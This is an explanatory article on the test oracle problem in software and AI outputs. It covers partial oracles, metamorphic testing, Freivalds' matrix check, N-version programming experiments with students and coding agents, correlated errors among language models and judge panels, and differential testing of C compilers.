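# The oracle problem for AI outputs: checking answers when the truth is not cheaply known

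## What an oracle is, and what can replace one

In software testing, a test oracle is any procedure or person that decides whether a program's output is correct. An oracle can be a table of expected results, an older program that the testers trust, or a specialist who reads the output. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one takes too much money or effort. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. They collected 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012.

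AI systems that produce text have made the oracle problem much more common. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, can draft a legal memo, a forecast or a computer program in seconds, but somebody must then check whether the result is right. The time or money needed to decide whether one output is acceptable is the verification cost. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) points out that text to test a model with is plentiful, but labels from people marking its outputs correct or incorrect are few and expensive.

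### Weyuker's non-testable programs

Research on software testing usually assumed that the tester, or some external mechanism, can accurately decide whether an output is correct. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called this the oracle assumption and argued that it was unrealistic for many programs. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if an oracle is possible in theory but determining the correct output is too difficult in practice. The name is a little misleading, since people do test such programs, though not by comparing each output with the correct answer.

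She described three classes of them. Some programs are written to find an answer that nobody has; there would be no need to write them, in the words that Barr and colleagues quote, "if the correct answer were known". Others produce too much output for anyone to check all of it. In the third class, the tester has misunderstood what the program should do, and so trusts an oracle based on a different specification from the one the programmer worked to.

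Weyuker also noticed that people often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. In her example, a company comptroller saw a figure of $300 for the company's assets and knew it was wrong, but did not know the correct total. Cem Kaner gives an arithmetical example in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. Few people know offhand what 1.465732 × 2.74312 is, but anyone can reject 7,000,000. A check like this, which can show that some outputs are wrong without establishing the right one, is a partial oracle.

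Weyuker's sine example shows how much a partial oracle can do. Suppose a program returns a value for sin 42°, and the tester knows only that sin 30° = 0.5 and sin 45° = 0.7071. The sine rises between 0° and 90°, so sin 42° must be less than 0.7071. The curve also bends downwards there, so a straight line between two of its points runs below it. At 42°, the line from the 30° point to the 45° point has the height 0.5 + (12/15) × 0.2071 = 0.6657. The correct value therefore lies between 0.6657 and 0.7071. The tester can reject 0.5 or 0.7431 (the cosine of 42°), but not 0.69, which is about 3 per cent above the true value of 0.6691.

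### Four partial oracles

The sine bounds are a property check, which tests one output against a condition that every correct output must meet. Even very crude property checks can be useful. An American ZIP code has five or nine digits, so a program that prints one with seven digits has a bug. Some conditions apply to nearly every program, and the most familiar is that it should not crash.

A pseudo-oracle is a separately produced answer to the same task that the tester compares with the first. Suppose one team computes sines from a power series and another team, working alone, interpolates in a table. If the two programs return 0.6691 and 0.6619 for the sine of 42°, at least one is wrong, though the comparison does not show which. With more than two versions, engineers who build fault-tolerant systems can use a vote at run time, running the versions in parallel and taking the output on which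 enough of them agree. Both methods can miss a common-mode failure, in which separately produced answers are wrong on the same input. If both teams' programs return 0.6619, the comparison does not reveal the error. In the Launch Interceptor Program experiment, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Differential testing applies the same comparison on a large scale, usually to systems that already exist. The tester runs several of them on the same inputs and investigates every disagreement. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, developed the method on compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. He explained the motive: "The ugliest problem in testing is evaluating the result of a test." A computer can generate millions of inputs and discard those on which the systems agree,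 so people only have to look at the few that remain. For example, suppose three C compilers are tested on the expression −7 / 2 in whole-number arithmetic. If the compiled programs print −3, −3 and 3, the last compiler probably has a bug. If they print −3, −3 and −4, there may be no bug, because the C standard of that time let each compiler choose which way to round. McKeeman lists such permitted differences among the main obstacles to the method.

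The remaining partial oracle, the metamorphic relation, needs only one system. It is a rule saying how correct outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a known way. The usual example, which appears in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016), is the identity sin x = sin(180° − x). The tester runs the program on a source input, say 42°, and then on the follow-up input, 138°. If the outputs are 0.6691 and 0.6781, the tester knows that at least one of them is wrong without looking up either sine.

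Formally, let f be the function that the program should compute. A metamorphic relation is an implication between a relation R_i among two or more inputs and a relation R_o among their outputs:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

For the sine, R_i is x₂ = π − x₁ and R_o is f(x₁) = f(x₂). Cho and colleagues turn this into a test that reports a fault when the inputs satisfy R_i but the program's outputs do not satisfy R_o. Unlike a property check, which applies to each run alone, a metamorphic relation needs at least two runs.

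The output relation need not be equality. For example, adding a keyword to a web search should not increase the number of results. Segura and colleagues show a search engine that satisfies this relation, returning about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". The follow-up input can also depend on outputs the program has already produced, under the wider definition of R_i that Xu, Terragni and colleagues (2023) adopt in *MR-Scout*. Suppose a route planner returns a shortest path of length 10 from a to b that runs through a junction v. The tester can then request the shortest paths from a to v and from v to b, and their lengths must add up to 10. The tester could not have written these follow-up inputs before the first run, because v came from its output.

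Different relations detect different errors. Suppose a faulty program adds 0.02 to every sine. It returns 0.6891 for both 42° and 138°, so it satisfies sin x = sin(180° − x), and 0.6891 lies within the bounds worked out above. The relation sin(−x) = −sin x exposes the error, because the program returns −0.6491 for −42° when the relation requires −0.6891.

### What a violation proves, and what a pass proves

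Each of the four checks tests a necessary condition, meaning one that holds whenever all the outputs are correct. If the condition fails, at least one output is wrong. A pass proves little on its own, because outputs can be wrong in ways that do not violate the condition.

A failed property check points to a single output, but a failed comparison or metamorphic relation involves at least two, so a person or another check has to find the wrong one.

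The proof also holds only if the condition is necessary. The shortest route from a to b is as long as the shortest route from b to a if every street runs both ways. In a city with one-way streets the two lengths can differ, and a tester who applies the relation there will report errors in a correct program. A pseudo-oracle or differential test likewise depends on the task having one correct answer, so that two correct programs must agree. Where several answers are acceptable, agreement is not a necessary condition, and a disagreement alone does not prove an error.

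Programs that agree on an answer can all be wrong. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) audits tests generated with the help of a language model. The audit runs every selected input on a panel of programs that had already been accepted as solutions, and keeps a test only if all of the programs finish and agree with the expected output. The paper calls such a test "panel-confirmed" rather than correct, because the accepted programs may share a defect. The audit removes a test if there is disagreement, but this does not establish that the expected output was false.

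How strongly a pass suggests that an output is correct depends on the share of errors the check catches. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and the check never rejects a correct one. If it catches 12 of the errors, 88 outputs pass and 8 of those, about 9 per cent, are wrong. If it catches only 2, 98 pass and 18 of those are wrong, about 18 per cent, which is hardly better than the original 20. The number of checks an output has passed is a poor guide to whether it is correct, because ten checks that all catch the same 2 errors still miss the other 18.

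### False alarms and missed errors

Barr and colleagues give exact names to the two ways in which an oracle can be right. They begin from the ground truth, the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it, and imagine an ideal oracle G that always judges in accordance with it. Let D be a real oracle and a an observed piece of program behaviour, such as an input together with the output it produced. D(a) means that D accepts the behaviour, and G(a) means that the behaviour is in fact correct. Then:

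- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

They add that, in general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete. In these terms, a partial oracle that checks a truly necessary condition is complete but seldom sound. Other authors use "sound" the other way round, for a tool that reports only real errors, so readers have to find out which meaning a writer intends.

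A false alarm occurs when a check reports an error where there is none, and a missed error occurs when a check passes a wrong output. Kaner calls these "the false alarm" and "the miss", and gives an example of each from the tester Doug Hoffman. A test that requires a network printer to print a page within one minute will raise a false alarm if the printer is working correctly but another computer has just sent it a long document. An automated test that checks only the sum will miss the error in a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and print 4.

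Judging a check requires both its false alarm rate and its rate of missed errors. A useless check can get a perfect score on one of them by accepting everything, which raises no false alarms, or by rejecting everything, which misses no errors.

Barr and colleagues also allow for a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting. If its judgments are better than coin tosses by a fixed margin, a tester can repeat them to become as confident as needed. This works only if the repetitions are independent.

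### A cheap checker: Freivalds' test

Sometimes checking an answer takes far less work than producing it, and the checker can control the chance of missing an error. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published the standard example in 1977.

Freivalds' test checks a claim that a matrix C is the product of two matrices A and B, each a square table of numbers with n rows and n columns. The checker picks a random column r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The checker multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, which gives A(Br), and separately multiplies C by r. If A(Br) and Cr differ, C is wrong. If they are equal, C passes this round, and the checker may draw a new r and repeat.

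A small example shows how the check can miss an error or catch it. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The true product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). Suppose the claimed product C has the rows (5, 9) and (10, 20), with two wrong entries whose errors cancel when added. With r = (1, 1), both A(Br) and Cr equal (14, 30), so the check misses the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) is (4, 10) and Cr is (5, 10), which proves C wrong. Two of the four possible choices of r expose the error.

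Any wrong C passes a round with probability at most one half. To prove this, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. With all the other entries of r fixed, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes row i of Dr by d. Row i can therefore be zero for at most one of those two values, and the random choice picks that value with probability one half. Each round draws a new r independently, so a wrong C passes k rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. A correct C always passes in exact arithmetic, but with rounded decimals the checker has to allow a small tolerance.

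Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications of numbers. Recomputing AB by the schoolbook method takes n³. For n = 1,000, one round takes about 3 million multiplications and recomputing AB takes a billion, so 20 rounds take about 6 per cent as many as recomputing.

Faster methods of multiplying matrices narrow the gap between recomputing and checking but do not close it. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs about n^2.81 operations, and many researchers expected that the exponent could come down to 2, in which case recomputing would have taken hardly more operations than checking. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest attainable exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the proof, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in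 Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presents the algorithm that reaches this exponent. For large enough matrices, then, a fixed number of rounds of Freivalds' test needs fewer operations than any method of redoing the multiplication. The result describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, and running times on actual machines depend on much else.

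Freivalds' test has another advantage over the sine relations. The checker picks r at random, so the bound holds for every wrong C, however the error arose, provided that whoever supplied C could not predict r. A pseudo-oracle has no such guarantee, because it can miss mistakes that the two programs share, and repeating the comparison on the same input does not help catch them.

### What open-ended output takes away

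Freivalds' checker tests whether C equals AB. That requirement is exact, only one matrix meets it, and a computer can tell whether two columns of numbers are equal. Much of what people now request from language models has no exact requirement, no single correct answer, and no equality test that a computer can run.

Many requests have more than one acceptable answer. Two good summaries of a report may share hardly a sentence, and two competent lawyers may build different arguments for the same client. For such requests, the permitted differences that troubled McKeeman at the edges of the C language are the normal case. Comparing separately produced answers word for word produces almost only false alarms, and a looser comparison misses real errors.

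Comparing free-text outputs requires judgment. A natural relation for a language model is that it should give the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. To check this, someone has to decide whether the second question really is a paraphrase and whether the two answers mean the same thing, and each decision needs its own oracle. A model that misinterprets its task also rarely crashes, and instead returns fluent sentences, as it does when it is right.

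*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes the oracle problem in testing model judges, which are language models used to grade another model's output or their own. To test a judge, researchers need answers they know are bad. If they spoil good answers mechanically, for instance by changing a figure, a program can confirm that each change took place. If they instead ask a model to write a "fluent but incorrect response", they cannot be sure what it has produced. An odd-looking item may be a genuine wrong answer or a text that was cut short, and researchers can only tell by reading it, which is the laborious step an oracle should have spared them.

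The lack of a clear specification is the most serious problem, because testers derive necessary conditions from the specification. Barr and colleagues observe that software documentation in ordinary language is often partial and ambiguous, and a one-line request to a chatbot is vaguer than most documentation. Someone who types "write a short overview of our pension options" has not said how short, for whom, or which omissions would matter. Two people who check the result may therefore apply different standards. They are like Weyuker's tester with the mistaken specification, except that they have no correct version to compare theirs with.

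A language model can write the missing checks itself. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the growing research on this approach, warns that two checks can look identical even though one encodes a written requirement and the other only the model's guess at what the requirement was. When an output fails a check based on a guess, the error may be in the guess rather than the output.

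## The Launch Interceptor Program: do independent versions fail independently?

A second version of a program is less useful as a pseudo-oracle the more often both versions fail on the same input. Software engineers argued in the 1980s over how often this happens in N-version programming, a method of making software fault-tolerant that Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. N teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs.

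The case for the method rested on a calculation. A system of three versions fails when at least two of them fail. If each version fails on a share q of the inputs, and the failures are independent, the system fails on a share 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³. For q = 0.001, this is about three inputs in a million, compared with a thousand in a million for a single version. The method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avizienis called it, was that teams working independently would seldom make similar errors at the same point.

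### The 1986 experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the independence assumption. They reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1985), and the journal version that most people cite followed in January 1986.

Twenty-seven graduate and senior undergraduate students at the two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The Launch Interceptor Program determines whether to launch a missile against an incoming threat. It takes radar points in a plane and a list of parameters, and evaluates 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results using a table of ANDs and ORs and outputs 241 true-or-false values, including the launch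 decision. The students' programs averaged 554 lines.

After the students had tested their own programs, each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson drew a fresh set of inputs for each program because a common set would have filtered out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs, generated to match a pattern of use that people at Boeing considered realistic. They compared the outputs with those of a reference program, and a program failed on an input if any of the 241 values it produced was wrong.

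Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on about 9,000.

The independence hypothesis predicts how often at least two versions should fail on the same input. Let qᵢ be the share of inputs on which version i fails. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no version fails, that exactly one fails, and that two or more fail are:

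P₀ = ∏ᵢ (1 − qᵢ)

P₁ = Σᵢ qᵢ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − qⱼ)

Pₘ = 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the versions fail independently, the expected number of coincident failures over T inputs is μ = T·Pₘ, with standard deviation σ = √(T·Pₘ(1 − Pₘ)). For example, two versions that fail on 1,000 and 2,000 of a million inputs should fail together on about 2. If K is the observed number of coincident failures, then z = (K − μ)/σ is how many standard deviations K lies from μ, and a z above 2.576 rejects independence at the 99 per cent level.

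Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of tests on which more than one of the 27 programs would fail if they failed independently. The observed number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence for the Launch Interceptor Program and warned against reliability calculations that assume it.

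### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment in a series of papers. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

The main objection was that a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced a different result. Six teams there each wrote a version of a flight-control program, and of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this count is irrelevant to independence. A voting system compares outputs, so what matters is whether versions fail on the same input, which the UCLA papers did not report. In Knight and Leveson's own programs, seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite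 different parts of the code, had caused versions to fail on the same input.

The critics also blamed a casual programming process and weak testing. Knight and Leveson replied that the versions had lower failure rates than those in any earlier UCLA experiment that had published them. They also explained that the 200 inputs were a condition for entering the experiment, not a substitute for the students' own testing. More testing might not have helped, because Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found in a separate study of eight versions that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures.

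The critics compared the size of the tasks by the length of their specifications, 6 pages for Knight and Leveson's and 64 for UCLA's. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because they had removed everything about how to write the program, so that the versions could differ. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which gave its versions less freedom to differ.

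Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of its versions make the same error. If they fail in different ways, the voter can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson held that a system also fails if it returns no answer when one is required. That is reasonable for a missile or an aircraft, but Joseph's distinction matters to a tester who only wants to detect errors, because two different wrong answers still show that at least one version is wrong.

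The best evidence against the critics came from a repeat experiment. A group that included Kelly and was led by David Eckhardt of NASA analysed 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also found that they did not fail independently. Using students remained a weakness of all these experiments. But in the 1986 experiment, the faults of a participant with more than ten years of professional experience correlated with those of a student who had none, and every correlated failure involved versions from both universities.

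### Why separate work leads to shared failures

Programmers who never communicate still face the same problem, and some inputs are harder than others. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs and found that different logical errors could cause correlated failures, because some special cases are difficult in several parts of the solution at once. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, an analysis of 20 redundant programs, likewise attributes coincident failures to both related and unrelated errors.

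Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already worked out the theory in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*. Imagine drawing versions at random from all those that programmers might write, and let θ(x) be the probability that such a version fails on input x. Two versions drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

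E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the joint failure rate we would expect if versions failed independently. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose each version fails with probability 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1 per cent of all inputs, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or 100 in a million, even though the versions were written separately.

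An input's difficulty θ also determines how much voting helps. A majority of three versions fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, so voting reduces a failure probability of 0.1 to 0.028, reduces 0.4 only to 0.352, and raises 0.6 to 0.648. Voting therefore removes most of the errors that few versions make, but makes failure more likely on inputs that most versions get wrong.

### The repetition with coding agents

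N-version programming remained rare partly because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Coding agents, language models with software that lets them write, run and correct programs, have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students.

The researchers combined 23 models, running in five agent systems, with three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), which gave 69 configurations. Each configuration was asked to write one program and received the original specification word for word, 15 examples of inputs with outputs, and a routine for comparing decimals. The oracle was a new reference program in Python, which the researchers checked with 82 tests. As in 1986, a program had to pass tests on 200 random inputs, and 48 did. Of the other 21 configurations,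 12 never delivered the required program, 5 wrote programs that crashed at once, and 4 wrote programs that gave a wrong output.

On 429 of the million inputs, at least two of the 48 versions failed. If the versions failed independently, the expected number would be 115.36 (z = 29.20). The table compares the two experiments, with failures counted per million inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
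|---|---|---|
| Versions in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures of a single version | about 700 | 387.44 |
| Failures of the worst version | about 9,000 | 10,469 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115.36 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures of a majority vote of three | about 40 | 130.99 |

The pooled ratio of 429 to 115 understates how alike the agents' failures were, because the one very bad version raises the expected number. Among the 13 Pascal versions alone, independence predicts 2.70 coincident failures, and there were 419. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 versions that failed at all, 121 were pairs in which both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of those 121 pairs were of versions written by different agents or in different languages.

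Most of the shared failures come from one geometrical mistake. Conditions 9 and 14 test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program needs to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many versions computed the circumcircle instead, the circle that passes through all three points, which is much too large when the triangle is nearly flat. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has radius 13. If the given radius is 6, a faulty version wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

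Ron and colleagues attribute most of the common failures to weaknesses in the specification, but their fault analysis only partly supports this. They found an ambiguity in conditions 3 and 10, which concern angles: two formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic give different results under the specified rounding when the values are very close. The circle condition, however, has one correct reading, and the versions that used the circumcircle got the geometry wrong. A clearer specification might have warned the agents, but only by teaching them the geometry. The shared faults in the students' programs were also mostly in particular geometric computations.

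### How voting helps when independence fails

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 groups of three from the 48 versions and took the majority vote of each. Mean failures fell from 387.44 for single versions to 130.99 for the groups, and the share that never failed rose from 56 to 68 per cent.

A majority vote of three versions fails only where at least two of them fail together, so it corrects every error that one version makes alone, whether or not failures are independent. Of the 11,844 groups without a failure, 10,296 had at least two flawless members, which is enough to make the group flawless.

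Much of the fall in the mean number of failures comes from outvoting a single bad program. The version with 10,469 failures accounts for 218 of the mean of 387. In a group of three, the other two members nearly always overrule it, and no group failed on more than 419 inputs. Without that version, the mean would be 173 for single programs and between 112 and 140 for groups of three. Voting still gives valuable protection to someone who cannot tell which program is bad.

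Voting would have been far more effective if the versions had failed independently. The 115 expected coincidences are spread over 1,128 pairs of versions, and each pair belongs to 46 of the groups of three, so an average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million instead of 131. Voting helped the students' programs more, reducing the failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for single versions to 0.00004 for groups of three, according to Knight and Leveson's reply. The factor for the agents' programs was 3. But if the students' programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been at most 0.0000015.

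One specification cannot show how agents fail in general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then checked whether pairs of the remaining programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. On ordinary inputs, 66 per cent of pairs did so significantly more often, and on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 72 per cent did.

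They measured the value of voting as its gain over single programs, expressed as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Suppose single programs solve 80 per cent of problems and a vote among independent programs would solve 90 per cent. If the actual vote solves 84 per cent, the share is 0.4. Votes among three programs achieved a share of 0.43, and votes among five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, the shares fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all.

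Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote of five. No combination of models did better than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. The twelve models did not include the largest available at the time, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer models.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs shared a misconception. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions, when the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. The 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, which made their errors look more varied than they were, because the same misconception caused different programs to fail different tests.

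### When two models give the same wrong answer

Programs vary in how often they fail and in how much their failures overlap. For questions with short answers, a more direct measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If their wrong answers usually differ, comparing them exposes the error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated this rate from the published answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions.

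In one collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give 33 per cent. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options to a question, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent guessers would agree more often than that. But a tester who relies on disagreement to find errors will miss these shared ones whatever their cause.

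Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after allowing for company and design. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so this result doesn't come from accurate models agreeing on right answers.

Kim and colleagues do not establish the cause. One likely reason is that a weak model's errors include many near-guesses, which scatter over the options. A strong model makes few errors, and these tend to fall on questions where one wrong option looks especially plausible, so another strong model picks it too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes such options on legal questions, where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Shared training text may also teach models the same misconceptions.

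Errors in the answer key could have the same effect, because two models that both give the true answer are then both marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looked for this in questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. On 29 of 529 questions, the models agreed but were far from the key. Four of these had independently checkable values, and the models were right on all four. But removing all 29 hardly changed the typical error, so a faulty key explains little of that error in this study.

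Nogueira and colleagues found that their stronger models failed on less similar sets of tests than their weaker ones did, so accuracy does not raise every kind of correlation. This result is compatible with that of Kim and colleagues, who compared the wrong answers themselves rather than whether programs failed the same tests.

Shared errors also distort a model judge's scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Weaker models scored higher than they should have, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. Stronger models lost marks on questions that they got right and the judge got wrong.

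### Does a more varied panel help?

Choosing models from different companies seems the obvious remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

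k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

A panel of such judges is equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes, however many judges it has. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time; if they were independent, they would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. The panel as a whole scored 72.0 per cent, and its best member scored 71.8 per cent.

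An average correlation between pairs of models can still hide how often every model is wrong at once. When that happens, a vote, or any other rule that picks one of the models' answers, must be wrong too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found 17 that every model got wrong. No rule for choosing among their answers could therefore score above 94.8 per cent on the 330 questions. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3 per cent of questions, but the actual rate was 5.2 per cent.

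A vote may miss the correct answer even when at least one model has it. On the Colombian legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Mixing families does reduce the correlation of errors, though sometimes hardly at all. On the estimation questions it was 0.833 within families and 0.825 across them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a larger reduction may achieve little. If two checkers have error rates q₁ and q₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

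P(both wrong) = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

Two checkers with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent will both be wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, and in up to 5 per cent if the better checker shares all its errors with the other. Choosing a more varied pair lowers the error correlation, ρ, but not the rate expected under independence, which rises if the new partner is less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of true-or-false classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairing across model families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly.

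Choosing models by their behaviour works somewhat better than choosing them by maker. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similarly two models write by comparing how well a compression program could shorten their replies together and separately. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than groups of equal ability. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among different models can select correct answers better than a model trained to score each reasoning step, and identifies weakly correlated errors as the decisive condition.

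### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If checkers did err independently, a tester could work out how accurate they are without knowing a single correct answer. Suppose three checkers each answer the same yes-or-no questions, and checker i is right with probability pᵢ, whatever the correct answer is. Two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The rate at which checkers 1 and 2 agree is therefore

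a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2p₁p₂.

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives an expression that factorises:

2a₁₂ − 1 = 1 − 2p₁ − 2p₂ + 4p₁p₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give equations of the same form. Multiplying the equations for pairs 1–2 and 1–3 and dividing by the one for 2–3 leaves only checker 1:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Everything on the right is observable. Taking the square root gives p₁ if the checkers are better than chance. Without that condition, replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p fits the agreement rates equally well.

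If three independent checkers each have accuracy 0.8, any two of them agree at a rate of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For each pair, 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 0.36. Hence 2p₁ − 1 = 0.6 and p₁ = 0.8, which matches the accuracy we started with.

If the three checkers still have accuracy 0.8 but make all their errors on the same questions, they always agree. Every agreement rate is then 1, so the formula gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 1 and p₁ = 1, which is perfect accuracy, even though the checkers are wrong on one question in five.

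Partly shared errors also inflate the estimate of accuracy. With an error correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's average, two of these checkers are both wrong on 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 10.4 per cent of questions. They disagree on 2 × (20 − 10.4) = 19.2 per cent and agree on 80.8 per cent. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 0.89, which implies an error rate of 11 per cent when the true rate is 20 per cent.

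Adding more unlabelled questions does not reduce this bias, because it only makes the estimates of the same agreement rates more precise. Gorbett and colleagues prove a related limit. When two checkers agree that one claim is true and its opposite false, their verdicts look the same whether both are right or both are wrong.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Across three datasets, between 8 and 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions of this kind were enough to prove that at least 2 to 11 per cent were false. The remaining shared errors produced no such contradictions, so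 finding them required the correct answers.

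## C compilers: comparing systems that should agree

Differential testing has worked especially well on C compilers. C has had several mature compilers for decades, including GCC and Clang, which uses the LLVM compiler components. A written standard defines what a valid C program means. Two compilers usually produce different instructions for the same program, so the tester runs both compiled programs and compares their printed output, which a computer can do exactly.

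### McKeeman's random programs

A string of random characters tests little of a compiler, because the compiler rejects it before most of its code has run. McKeeman, who worked at the computer maker Digital, therefore distinguished seven levels of test input, from random characters, through grammatically correct programs, to programs that run and print enough to show differences between compilers. Even the low levels exposed bugs, and one compiler crashed on the number 1E1000.

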